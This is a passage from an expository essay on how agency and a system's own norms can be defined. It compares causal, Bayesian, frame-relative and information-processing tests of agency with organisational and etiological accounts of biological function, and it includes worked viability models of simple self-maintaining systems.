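Somebody then rewires the heater so that it cools as strongly as it used to heat. The next time the room drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on and the room gets colder. The room stays below 20, so the heater stays on, and the temperature levels off at about −5 degrees. A better rule would be to switch the heater on only when the room is too warm. On a cold day the room would then settle at 10 degrees, which is much closer to 20. The thermostat keeps its old rule, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an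 agent.

However, if the designers had known that the heater would cool, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The design process responds to the effects of the thermostat's actions, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Retraining in a changed environment would produce a new policy, but once training has stopped and the policy is fixed, it generally carries on as before, as the thermostat does.

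This explains why a thermostat looks purposeful even though it cannot adapt. It does not fully explain agency, because the designers are the ones who respond to the heater, and they are already agents. Training is a better case because an automatic procedure responds instead, although somebody usually chooses the reward.

*E. coli* seems to be in the same position as the thermostat. Suppose someone altered its flagella so that the rotation that used to make it run now made it tumble, and vice versa. Its runs up the gradient would become shorter than its runs down, and it would drift away from the sugar, presumably until it starved. Only natural selection, over many generations, could produce a rule that worked again. On this definition, the agent would be the lineage together with selection, not the single cell. That would conflict with Christensen and Hooker's aim of making their notion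 of agency fit very simple organisms.

The causal test depends less on the observer than the comparison of descriptions does. Whether a thermostat would change its rule is a matter of fact, and people who want different things from it will get the same answer. But they must agree on which variables to include, and Kenton and colleagues accept that the classification depends on this choice. If a model includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the algorithms identify being in the right-hand square as the goal. If a person and a robot share a goal, the algorithms identify them as a single agent.

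The test also leaves more room for failure. The experiments establish the mouse's goal over many rounds, so if it slips and misses the cheese in one round, it has failed by a standard that doesn't come from that round. But a mouse that always chose the side with the smaller chance of cheese would respond to the consequences of its choices just as reliably. Since the theory assumes that agents choose what is best by their own goals, this mouse would have to count as successfully avoiding cheese.

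In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition. Their "functional agency" requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They describe this as autonomy in means. Functional agency does not require autonomy in ends, a stronger condition that they connect with normativity.

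### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start with a complete description of how a system works and ask whether its physical states can be consistently read as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see the true state of the world, but receives clues about it and earns rewards.

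Their machine has an internal state $m$. At each step it receives an input $i$ and moves to a new state $m'$, perhaps with some randomness, and its output depends only on its state. An interpretation assigns to each $m$ a probability distribution $\psi(h \mid m)$ over the states $h$ of an imagined outside world. It also includes a model, $\kappa$, of how this world responds to the machine's actions and produces its inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires, so that

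$\psi(h' \mid m') = \dfrac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, a)\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, a)\, \psi(h \mid m)}$

where $a$ is the action that goes with state $m$. If every output is also the best action given these beliefs and some reward, the machine solves the decision problem. Biehl and Virgo call the pair of machine and problem an agent.

A simple thermostat can meet this definition. Suppose a cold reading puts it in a state that switches the heater on, and a warm reading puts it in a state that switches the heater off. We can interpret the first state as certainty that the room is cold and the second as certainty that it is warm. We can also attribute to the thermostat a model in which the heater warms cold rooms and warm rooms usually stay warm for a while, and a reward for warmth minus a small penalty for fuel use. With suitable numbers, the beliefs follow the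 readings as Bayes' rule requires, and each output is the best available.

Rewiring the heater changes nothing inside the thermostat, so the interpretation remains consistent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent because it keeps its old rule. On Biehl and Virgo's definition, it is still an agent, but one with a false belief about the heater. It can fail, since the actions that are best according to its model may be bad in the real world. But it cannot reason badly, because the definition requires exact updating and the best possible choices, and a machine that was slightly off in either would not be an agent. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as an example, and say that they chose its assumptions for precision, not realism.

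The greater problem is that the same machine has many interpretations. If we swap "cold" and "warm" throughout the imagined world, the same equations let us interpret the thermostat as wanting a cold room, believing that the heater cools, and taking a cold reading as a sign of warmth. A heated room is a success under the original interpretation and a failure under the swapped one, and the machine's workings do not favour either.

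*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that the conditions for a consistent Bayesian interpretation are relatively weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), its companion paper, concludes that a system generally has many interpretations as an agent, and that it is doubtful whether algorithms can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Both papers therefore study "as-if" agency. It is worth knowing what it takes for a system to behave as if it were an agent, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something that real agents have.

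### Finding the system in the first place

All these tests start from a system that somebody has already picked out. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tried to find agents without being given a system first. He considered simple universes made of many variables that change step by step, under basically the same laws everywhere. A well-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, but no cell is labelled as part of an agent or an environment.

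Biehl looks for patterns, spread over space and time, in which every part makes the other parts more probable. If someone divides a pattern $x$ into blocks $x_b$, its *specific local integration* is

$\log \dfrac{p(x)}{\prod_b p(x_b)}$

A pattern's integration is positive if the whole pattern is more probable than it would be if its blocks occurred independently. For example, if two blocks each have probability 1/4 and occur together with probability 1/8, the pattern is twice as probable as the 1/16 expected under independence, and its integration is $\log 2$. The result depends on how one divides the pattern, so Biehl takes the lowest value over all possible divisions and counts the pattern as an entity if that value is positive. The idea is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones.

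If two gliders collide and one emerges, a method that identifies objects separately at each moment cannot determine which of the two it is. Using whole histories avoids this problem.

Someone must still choose the variables that describe the universe, but after that the calculation does not depend on what anyone wants from the result. It identifies entities, which need not be agents. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also have the property it detects. He defines action and perception for entities but not the pursuit of goals, so his account does not yet include anything an entity could fail at. He worked through only very small examples with two variables, and the calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations.

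The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a better-known way of drawing the boundary, which is part of what he calls the free-energy principle. It uses *Markov blankets*. The variables $b$ form a Markov blanket between internal variables $\mu$ and external variables $\eta$ if

$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\, p(\eta \mid b)$

So someone who knows $b$ learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. For a cell, the blanket might be the states of its membrane. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. According to the free-energy principle, a system that maintains such a blanket will look as if its internal states were inferring what is outside, and as if it were acting to keep its sensations close to what it expects.

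But Markov blankets are very common. In a row of falling dominoes, somebody who knows when the middle one fell learns nothing more about the right half by looking at the left half. The middle domino is a Markov blanket between the two halves, even though neither half is an agent.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more general criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the term, used Markov blankets as features of a statistical model, to work out which variables one can ignore. Work on the free-energy principle often treats the blanket as a boundary in the world, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone does not justify this step. The domino example supports their argument. If someone ties a thread from the first domino to the last, the middle one no longer separates the two halves, but it still separates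 them in any model that omits the thread.

The free-energy principle also leaves little room for a system's model of its surroundings to be wrong. Biehl and Virgo point out that the original version derives this model from the actual dynamics of the surroundings, so the two cannot differ. Under that version, a thermostat could not have a mistaken model of its heater.

### Agency relative to a frame

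Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can avoid choices of this kind. They use four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on an earlier choice, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

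A system's boundary depends on what one counts as part of it. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it. Kenton and colleagues point out that the source of an action depends on the choice of variables. One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One goal even fits every system, because if all outcomes have zero value, any behaviour is as good as any other. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

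Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. They make a good case that nobody can identify agents without making some choices, but those choices need not be arbitrary, because some may be better than others. If the rock aimed to convince people that it was a rock, one would expect it to act differently when they were harder to convince, and it would not. Abel and colleagues also choose examples of uncertain boundaries that favour their view. They discuss the stick and a neural network whose layers one can assign to the agent or to the environment, but not a cell that builds its own membrane, which is the kind of case that Barandiaran and colleagues rely on.

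The comparison with physics suggests a higher standard than Abel and colleagues meet. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it between frames and know which quantities stay the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work, so nobody can yet say what, if anything, about agency stays the same when the frame changes.

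### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They propose instead to measure how a system transforms its input. Write $I$ for the input and $R$ for the response, and ignore noise. In a Class I system, the response is the input multiplied by a factor that does not depend on it, $R(t) = \alpha(t)\, I(t)$, so one can work back from the response to the input. In a Class II system, $R(t) = T[I(t)]$, where the operation $T$ is fixed but can draw on a memory of past inputs and can lose information. In a Class III system, the operation itself changes in the light of the system's own responses:

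$R_t = T_t[I_t], \quad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not sufficient. To show that the classes differ measurably, they simulated a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received, and compared it with one that also adjusts its own sensitivity to its recent activity. When the input alternated between positive and negative, the ordinary memristor's response was out of step by a constant amount, while the self-adjusting memristor's response drifted further out of step.

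Kagan and colleagues' classification of thermostats is confusing. They put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. Class II seems to fit their definitions better, because nobody can work out a room's temperature just from knowing that its heater is on. Their simulation does not help, because its "thermostat" switches at a fixed rhythm, whatever the input.

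More seriously, one can redescribe Kagan and colleagues' Class III example, a self-adjusting memristor, as a Class II system. The device follows the same equations throughout. Kagan and colleagues count its sensitivity as part of the rule, so they conclude that the rule changes. Someone who counted the sensitivity as another internal state would conclude that the rule is fixed and the device has a longer memory. Whether the device adapts therefore depends on what one calls the rule, as Abel and colleagues said about adaptation. The hierarchy also doesn't specify what a system's goal is, so one can't use it to identify failures.

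### Whether a relative notion is enough

Someone who accepts frame-dependence can reasonably reply that science needs only a relative notion of agency. Questions about a system can have definite and important answers once people have agreed on a frame. For example, a program that recommends content might push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed safeguard, which is to reward the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. An earlier analysis found that the program would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that if the model comes from past data about users, the program's policy still depends on how its recommendations change them. Engineers who agree on the variables should agree on this result, even if they disagree about what agency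 is.

Abel and colleagues also suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. That is probably enough for an engineer, but people choose the frames, so anyone who wants to explain what agents are faces the regress of observers again. This would not have troubled Dennett, who took the intentional stance towards people as well. But predicting a system's behaviour does not show whether it has failed. One can predict the rewired thermostat's behaviour perfectly from its switching rule, and by that rule it is working well. It has failed only by the householder's standard. The householder has a reason to insist on that standard, because a room at −5 degrees is dangerous to live in, even though the thermostat works no worse at that temperature than at 20.

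## How can a system have norms of its own?

Many philosophers of biology think that a system's own norms come from its dependence on its own activity to keep existing. A freezing room endangers the householder because her body has to stay near 37 degrees. Her metabolism produces the heat that keeps it there, but metabolism slows and eventually stops if the body gets too cold. The thermostat lacks this dependence because it would still exist if it did nothing.

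### From self-maintenance to a standard

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, distinguishes two ways for things to last. An atom stays as it is, even in isolation, unless something hits it with enough energy. A cell is far from equilibrium and does not last in isolation. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), draw a similar contrast using a rock, whose lattice of molecules holds it together long after the magma has cooled. A damaged rock does no work to repair itself. Splitting it gives two smaller rocks, but a cell split at an arbitrary point usually dies because the processes that held it together stop.

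The argument that self-maintenance creates norms then goes like this:

1. Some systems last only as long as certain processes go on inside them.
2. In some of these systems, the processes help to create the conditions that they themselves need. A cell's metabolism, for instance, powers the pumps that bring in its raw materials.
3. What such a system does therefore affects whether it goes on existing. Some of its activities help to keep it going, while others make no difference or do damage.
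4. So the system's continued existence provides a standard for its activities, and this standard comes from how the system works, not from anyone watching it.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, state the conclusion in nearly these terms. The system must behave in a certain way or it will cease to exist, and they take the conditions of its existence to be the norms of its activity. Few people would dispute the first three steps, but a critic can say that the fourth only restates a fact about survival.

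The argument at least avoids the circularity of earlier definitions, because it defines autonomy without referring to wanting, trying or acting. Christensen and Bickhard point out that cybernetics explained goal-directed behaviour by feedback, and then explained feedback as regulation towards a goal. They instead define autonomy by two physical conditions that can occur separately: the system does work, and it holds together as a whole. A rock holds together without doing work, while a stream that turns a mill wheel does work that doesn't hold the stream together. A cell meets both conditions, and its work holds it together.

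It also gives a reason to say that the *E. coli* cell that drifts away from sugar has failed. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, the cell was successfully reaching a different goal. But it needs sugar, or some other source of energy, to build and run the receptors and motors it uses to find sugar. If it drifts into water that contains nothing it can use, it undermines the processes that keep it alive, regardless of any observer's opinion. In a well-stirred flask of broth, the same defect would do the cell little or no harm, so by this standard the cell would not be failing.

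### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave an influential description of such systems in the early 1970s and coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. The components interact in ways that continually regenerate the network that produced them, and they also make it a distinct unit in space. The loop between a cell's chemistry and its membrane is an example.

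A cell produces its own boundary, so it doesn't need an observer to draw one. The "workplace" in an office, by contrast, is one system only for the person who groups its contents together.

In their original account of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela held that purposes belong to an observer's description of an organism, not to the organism itself. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have purposes of their own. Under the original definition of autopoiesis, however, an organism can fail in only one way, which is that its network stops producing itself. Later theorists had to add regulation to explain how an organism can do better or worse while it is alive.

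Hooker's *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order* makes a different objection, arguing that autopoiesis directs attention to loops inside the organism and away from its dealings with the world. Humans get many of their amino acids from food instead of making them, which would look like a step backwards if self-production were the measure. Yet animals that rely more on their surroundings for materials can also hunt, hide, migrate and adjust their metabolism to what they are doing. Hooker thinks this growing ability to manage interaction is what needs explaining. His emphasis fits a definition of agency better, since agents are supposed to interact with their environment and not merely persist in it.

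### Normativity as process closure

In *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*, Christensen and Hooker describe normativity as "process closure". Going by Hooker's later text, a process closes when it restores the conditions from which it started. When an animal's blood sugar falls, it gets hungry and looks for food. Once it eats, its blood sugar recovers and it stops looking until its body has used up the sugar and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile, its metabolism replaces worn-out tissue. The two cycles have to fit together, because food must reach the tissues in a usable form when they need it. An unsuccessful hunt leaves the feeding cycle open, and if it stays open too long, neither cycle can continue.

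Christensen and Hooker also speak of *directed* processes. In Hooker's account, an organism's own organisation channels energy and materials to where they rebuild that organisation. For example, sunlight warms both a stone and a leaf, but the leaf's structure directs some of the energy into growing more leaf tissue.

Hooker says that for a single cell, the test of success is whether it continues to exist. Multicellular animals have developed internal signals that stand in for this test. Hunger signals low blood sugar, and feeling full signals that it has recovered. Animals can learn further norms from these signals. A young cheetah that breaks cover too soon goes hungry, and gradually learns how close it has to get before it charges. The distance matters only because misjudging it leaves the cheetah hungry, and hunger matters because the cheetah needs food to live.

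The cheetah is a good example of "normatively constrained" behaviour, because its sense of the right distance holds it back. The phrase fits the bacterium less well, because nothing in the cell compares its swimming with what it needs to survive. The norm constrains the bacterium's behaviour only in that cells die if they violate it badly enough.

Christensen and Bickhard extend the idea to the relations between a system's parts. Suppose that a system consists of three processes, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each of which needs the other two. $A$ can operate only if

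$B \in B_v, \quad C \in C_v, \quad E_k \in R_k \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n$

where $B_v$ and $C_v$ are the ranges of variation in $B$ and $C$ that $A$ can tolerate, and $R_k$ is the tolerable range of an environmental condition $E_k$, such as temperature. $B$ and $C$ have similar requirements. Norms, on this view, are limits like $B_v$. If $B$ leaves that range, $A$ stops, and since $B$ depends on $A$, $B$ soon stops as well.

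Heartbeat, metabolism and movement are related in this way. The heart circulates the blood that supplies the cells. The cells' metabolism powers the heart and the muscles an animal uses to breathe and eat. Breathing and eating, in turn, supply the metabolism.

The account applies widely. Christensen and Bickhard count species and cities as autonomous, and Hooker adds many business firms and nations. A city repairs itself and imports energy. If that is enough for it to have norms, it has norms of its own as well as those of its inhabitants, and it becomes hard to say which systems have no norms of their own. A more exact description of self-maintenance might help to identify them.

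### Constraints and closure

Montévil and Mossio (2015) offer one answer in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They distinguish *processes*, the changes in a system as energy and matter flow through it, from *constraints*, which act on processes without changing while they act. A pipe constrains the flow of water. In a cell, the standard example is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. A single enzyme molecule can take part in the same reaction thousands of times without changing.

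The time scale matters, because enzymes do wear out over hours or days. The cell then has to make new ones, and this also requires constraints. One constraint depends on another if the other acts on a process that produces or maintains it. If we write $C_j \rightarrow C_i$ when $C_i$ depends on $C_j$, a simplified loop in a cell is

$\text{ribosomes} \rightarrow \text{enzymes} \rightarrow \text{membrane} \rightarrow \text{ribosomes}$

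Ribosomes assemble proteins, including enzymes. Some of these enzymes make the molecules of the cell membrane, which keeps in the materials the cell uses to build ribosomes.

A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends on at least one other member, at least one other member depends on it, and these dependences connect the whole set. Without the last condition, two separate bacteria would together count as one closed set. The cell's constraints have closure, but the cell is open to energy and matter, since it takes in food and gives off heat and waste.

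The distinction helps exclude ordinary cycles. Rain feeds rivers, rivers run into the sea, and seawater evaporates and falls as rain. This is a loop of processes rather than constraints, because the rain turns into the river instead of staying unchanged while it acts on something else.

Closure also gives each part a role. Corti (2022), in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism*, explains that a part ought to do what the closed system needs from it because the system would collapse otherwise. Corti finds a similar idea in Hegel, who described an organism's members as both means and purposes for one another.

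### Why a candle flame is not enough

A candle flame also maintains itself. It keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Yet few people believe that a flame is an agent, or that it can do anything wrong.

Bickhard answers that a candle flame can only burn, and has no other way of behaving that might help when the wax runs low. A bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling, so it can change how it maintains itself when conditions change. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance.

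In 2009, Mossio and colleagues understood closure more loosely, as any circular dependence between an overall pattern and the small-scale processes that produce it. A flame has closure in that sense, so they accept that its activity has a norm, but they deny that its parts have functions. The chemicals in a flame all contribute to a single pattern, with no way to distinguish their contributions. A cell, by contrast, makes separate structures that contribute in different ways, such as a membrane that keeps substances in and DNA that serves as a template for proteins.

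They call this *organisational differentiation*, and it requires the system itself to produce distinct, localisable structures that each help to maintain it in a particular way. A flame may contain many kinds of molecule, but that variety isn't enough. When a system has such structures, it makes sense to say that one part has failed while the rest still work.

But a candle flame may have such structures. Michael Faraday pointed out in his lectures on the candle that a burning candle forms a cup. The flame melts the wax near the wick, while the air it draws upwards cools the outside and leaves a solid rim. The cup holds the liquid wax that feeds the flame. The burning candle therefore produces a localisable structure that helps keep it burning, and it renews the cup as it burns down.

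Flames on other fuels burn without cups, but this is a weak defence because Mossio and colleagues don't require a functional part to be indispensable to every system of its kind. A better reply is that a cell has thousands of structures that depend on one another, whereas the candle has perhaps one. This makes differentiation a matter of degree and leaves no sharp line between candles and cells. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected more generally that closure of constraints fits many simple systems that nobody would call alive. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017), Mossio and Bich themselves describe the status of simple self-organising systems as controversial.

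### When a part has a function

According to Mossio and colleagues, a trait has a function in a system if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. The system's organisation exerts constraints under which the trait is produced and maintained.
3. The system is organisationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive. The body also produces lungs, kidneys and many other structures, which help maintain it in other ways. The heart adds to the body's weight too, but this does not help maintain the body, so it is not one of the heart's functions.

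A trait can have a function without being essential to life. An organism can often maintain itself in more than one way, and Mossio and colleagues call each way a regime of self-maintenance. A sighted person depends on her eyes to find food and avoid danger. If she goes blind, she can survive by relying more on touch, hearing and other people, but her eyes still had a function in her earlier regime.

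The account also fits Larry Wright's 1970s definition of function. The function of $X$ is $Z$ if $X$ is there because it does $Z$, and $Z$ is a result of $X$'s being there. The heart is there because it pumps blood, since otherwise the body and the heart would die, and the blood circulates because the heart is there.

### The rival account from natural selection

Most philosophers who followed Wright explained "there because" differently. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the etiological account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of it. The function of kidneys is to filter blood because ancestral kidneys helped animals survive and reproduce by filtering blood.

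This account has advantages. It separates functions from side effects and lucky benefits, because selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for their weight. It attributes no functions to flames or hurricanes. It also fits the way biologists use evolutionary history to understand what a trait does. But it bases an organism's norms on the past of its species, while the organisational account bases them on how the organism works now. Three cases show the difference.

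Suppose a mutation gives a finch a longer beak than any of its ancestors had, and when food is scarce the finch feeds from crevices that other finches can't reach. The extra length has the function of reaching food as soon as the finch feeds itself this way, according to the organisational account, but not according to the etiological account, because selection has not had time to act on it. Christensen and Bickhard think this exposes an inconsistency in the etiological account. They reason that selection can favour a trait only if the trait is already useful, and that "useful" is a normative word, so selection cannot be the source of norms.

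This argument is weaker than it looks, because an etiologist can say that selection requires only that finches with longer beaks leave more offspring, which is a causal fact that involves no norm. If Christensen and Bickhard answer that helping an organism to survive is already a norm, they rely on the fourth step of their own argument. The finch example does show that, on the etiological account, a trait can help an organism before it counts as having a function. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a beak is doing for its owner.

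Malfunction is easier to explain on the etiological account than on the organisational one. For the etiologist, a stopped heart malfunctions because it doesn't do what hearts were selected to do. On the organisational account, a stopped heart seems to have no function to fail at, because it doesn't help to maintain anything. Mossio and colleagues define functions for *types* of trait, so they can say that the stopped heart belongs to a type that normally helps to maintain the organism. But then they have to explain, without appealing to its ancestry, what makes it a heart.

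Bickhard's more promising answer is to distinguish *serving* a function from *having* one. A heart serves a function when it pumps. It has the function because the rest of the body relies on something in that place to pump. When the heart stops, the other organs still need circulation for as long as they survive, so the heart is failing by the standard of what they need. Christensen and Bickhard therefore think of dysfunction as, most basically, an unmet need. Here the cells lack blood, and whether the heart is doing what it evolved to do is secondary.

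This also explains why some failures matter more than others. On the etiological account, mild shortsightedness and heart failure are equally cases of a trait not doing what selection favoured it for. Christensen and Bickhard can distinguish them because nearly everything in the body depends on the heart, while less depends on perfect eyesight. They can also include parts that help with a task without being specialised for it, such as the calf muscles, which help to circulate the blood when a person walks. Blood clots can form on long flights partly because passengers sit still and their calf muscles do less of this.

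When a machine circulates a patient's blood during heart surgery, nothing in the body relies on the heart. The answer therefore implies, oddly, that a heart that could never beat again would not be malfunctioning until someone switched off the machine. Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, try instead to explain malfunction through adaptive regulation, an organism's ability to adjust its own workings.

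Millikan's thought experiment about a lion is the hardest case for the etiological account. A lion appears by chance in the corner of a room, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. It breathes, gets hungry and hunts. But it has no ancestors, so on the etiological account its heart has no function, and if its heart stops, nothing has malfunctioned. Millikan accepts that such a double has no functions. Bickhard objects that functions then make no causal difference, because the two lions behave identically although only one has functions.

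Readers may reasonably doubt how much an impossible lion proves, since the etiological account is about the functions of traits that evolved, and biologists study no others. But the example should count for something in a theory of agency. It would be strange to deny that a lion stalking someone across a room has a goal just because the lion has no ancestors.

### Is the organisational account historical too?

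The lion is also a problem for the organisational account, which requires the organism's organisation to produce and maintain the trait. In the lion's first instant, its body has not yet produced or maintained its heart, so the heart fails this condition. A minute later, the heart meets it, because it has been pumping blood to the tissues that keep the heart alive. This suggests that the organisational account also requires a history, though a much shorter one.

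The philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez have argued that the organisational account is a version of the etiological one. They start with reproduction. If a trait must help to maintain the organism to have a function, sperm seems to have none, because it does nothing to keep a male animal alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, had answered this problem by considering an organisation that includes both parents and offspring. Sperm helps to maintain this larger organisation, which in turn produces more animals that make sperm.

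Artiga and Martínez reply that this explains an animal's trait by what the same trait did in its ancestors, as the etiological account does. They think the point also holds within a single life, since only earlier heartbeats can explain why the heart exists today. If so, two organisms that are identical now could differ in their functions because of their pasts, and Bickhard's objection about the two lions would also apply to the organisational account.

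Mossio and Saborido answered that this objection misunderstands closure. The relevant system is a network of dependencies, not a lineage of animals, and having a function means having a place in that network. One can describe the network without saying when each thing produced another.

This reply succeeds in part. If a heart's function has to explain why the heart is present, as Wright wanted, then the account must include some history, because causes precede their effects. Describing the dependences without mentioning dates does not change this. But a function may only have to supply a standard by which the heart can fail, and for that it is enough that other organs depend on the heart now. The new lion's heart meets this requirement from the start. An account of agency needs the standard more than the explanation, so defenders could stop claiming to explain why the heart is there and still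 keep their norms.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose

A purpose is *extrinsic* if a designer or user sets it, and *intrinsic* if the system's own organisation does. *E. coli*'s need for food is intrinsic, while the thermostat's target of 20 degrees is extrinsic, because neither the sensor nor the switch depends on the room's temperature to keep existing.

The distinction goes back to Kant. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that defenders of the organisational account often cite his description of an organism as an "organised and self-organising being". Kant contrasted organisms with watches. The wheels of a watch move one another but do not make one another, and a watch cannot replace a missing wheel.

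Mossio and Bich ground intrinsic purpose in closure of constraints. They allow that symbioses and ecosystems might have it, but think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology does. Their view does not depend on what a system is made of, so a machine whose parts continually rebuilt one another, and which would fall apart if they stopped, would have the organisation they describe.

The two kinds of purpose can also occur in one system. Drug companies put the human gene for insulin into *E. coli* and grow the cells in large tanks. Producing insulin is the cells' purpose only from the companies' point of view, since the cells don't use insulin and making it takes energy and materials they could use to grow. Cells that lose the gene often outgrow those that keep it, which is a failure by the companies' standard but not by the cells' own.

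## How can such a norm be written down, and broken by degrees?

A starving bacterium is worse off than a well-fed one, although both are alive. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that autopoiesis cannot account for this difference, because a network of processes either has it or lacks it. An autopoietic cell may be robust, meaning it survives some disturbances. But if it can survive in both weak and strong sugar solutions, the definition of autopoiesis gives no reason to call swimming from the weak one to the strong one an improvement.

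Di Paolo therefore added the property of *adaptivity*. When its states are close enough to the boundary of viability, an adaptive system can, in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies towards the boundary from tendencies away from it. It then regulates its states and its relation to the environment to slow or reverse the tendencies towards the boundary, so that it does not reach the boundary with an outward velocity.

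A lizard, for example, will die if its body temperature goes above 45 degrees. The phrase "in some circumstances" allows for failure, since there may be no shade nearby. The lizard can regulate its own state by panting, or its relation to the environment by moving off a hot rock. At 30 degrees it need not do either, because it is not close to the boundary. At 42 degrees, its response must depend on whether its temperature is rising or falling, as well as on the temperature itself. Panting still counts as regulation even if it only slows the rise. "With an outward velocity" means that the lizard reaches 45 degrees while still getting hotter, so it does not violate the condition if it touches 45 and then cools down.

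None of this requires a mind. The lizard distinguishes the two tendencies if they have different effects on what it does next. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that the definition is hard to apply because it does not specify how close is close enough, or how to measure a tendency.

In the tradition that runs from Ashby to Beer, the modeller usually draws the boundary. In some models of simple cells, the chemistry sets it, but only crudely, because the cell dies when its membrane bursts or its last catalyst molecule disappears. A real cell generally loses the ability to maintain itself long before it falls apart.

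### A map with room for dying

Barandiaran and Egbert built a model in which the important boundary follows from the chemistry. It has two quantities, the concentration $A$ of the cell's own metabolic material and the concentration $F$ of food. The material turns food into more of itself, and it also decays:

$\dfrac{dA}{dt} = \dfrac{k_f}{2} F A^2 - \dfrac{k_b}{6} A^3 - k_d A$

The first term is production, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. With Barandiaran and Egbert's values for the three constants ($k_f = 1$, $k_b = 0.45$ and $k_d = 1$), the cell always decays to nothing when $F$ is below about 1.09. When $F$ is 1.4, the cell has a stable living state at $A = 7.57$, a stable dead one at $A = 0$, and an unstable state between them at about 1.76. A cell with more material than this tends towards 7.57, and a cell with less dwindles to nothing. The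 threshold at 1.76 follows from the reaction rates rather than being set by hand.

They then divide the living states into regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will persist if the food stays as it is. In the *precarious* region, it is alive but will die unless the food increases. In the *terminal* region, it is alive but will die whatever happens to the food, because the food inside it can only increase so much. For example, its membrane might limit how fast food enters.

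A simpler equation, which is only an illustration and does not come from their paper, makes the regions easy to calculate. Let $x$ be the amount of the system's own material and $s$ the food supply:

$\dfrac{dx}{dt} = \dfrac{s x^2}{1 + x^2} - x$

The first term is again production. It grows with $x$, because the material helps to make more of itself, but it can't exceed $s$. The second term is decay. The two balance when $x = 0$, and also whenever

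$x + \dfrac{1}{x} = s$

At $s = 2.5$, this has two solutions. The system is stable at $x = 2$ and unstable at $x = 0.5$. It recovers from just above 0.5 but runs down from just below it. Since $x + 1/x$ is never less than 2, no living state can last when $s$ is below 2.

Suppose that food can never rise above 2.5. The regions then look like this:

| Region | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
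| Viable | $x = 1$, $s = 2.5$ | The system grows towards $x = 2$ |
| Precarious | $x = 1$, $s = 1.8$ | The system declines, but more food would save it |
| Terminal | $x = 0.4$, $s = 1.8$ | The system declines, and even $s = 2.5$ would not save it |

In the precarious example, production is 0.9 and decay is 1, so the system is losing material. If the food supply returns to 2.5 at that moment, production rises to 1.25 and the system recovers. If the supply stays at 1.8, $x$ falls to 0.5 after about 4.7 units of time and to 0.4 after about 5.4. If the supply returns to 2.5 only when $x$ has reached 0.4, production rises to 0.34, which is still less than the decay of 0.40, so the system dies even though the shortage is over.

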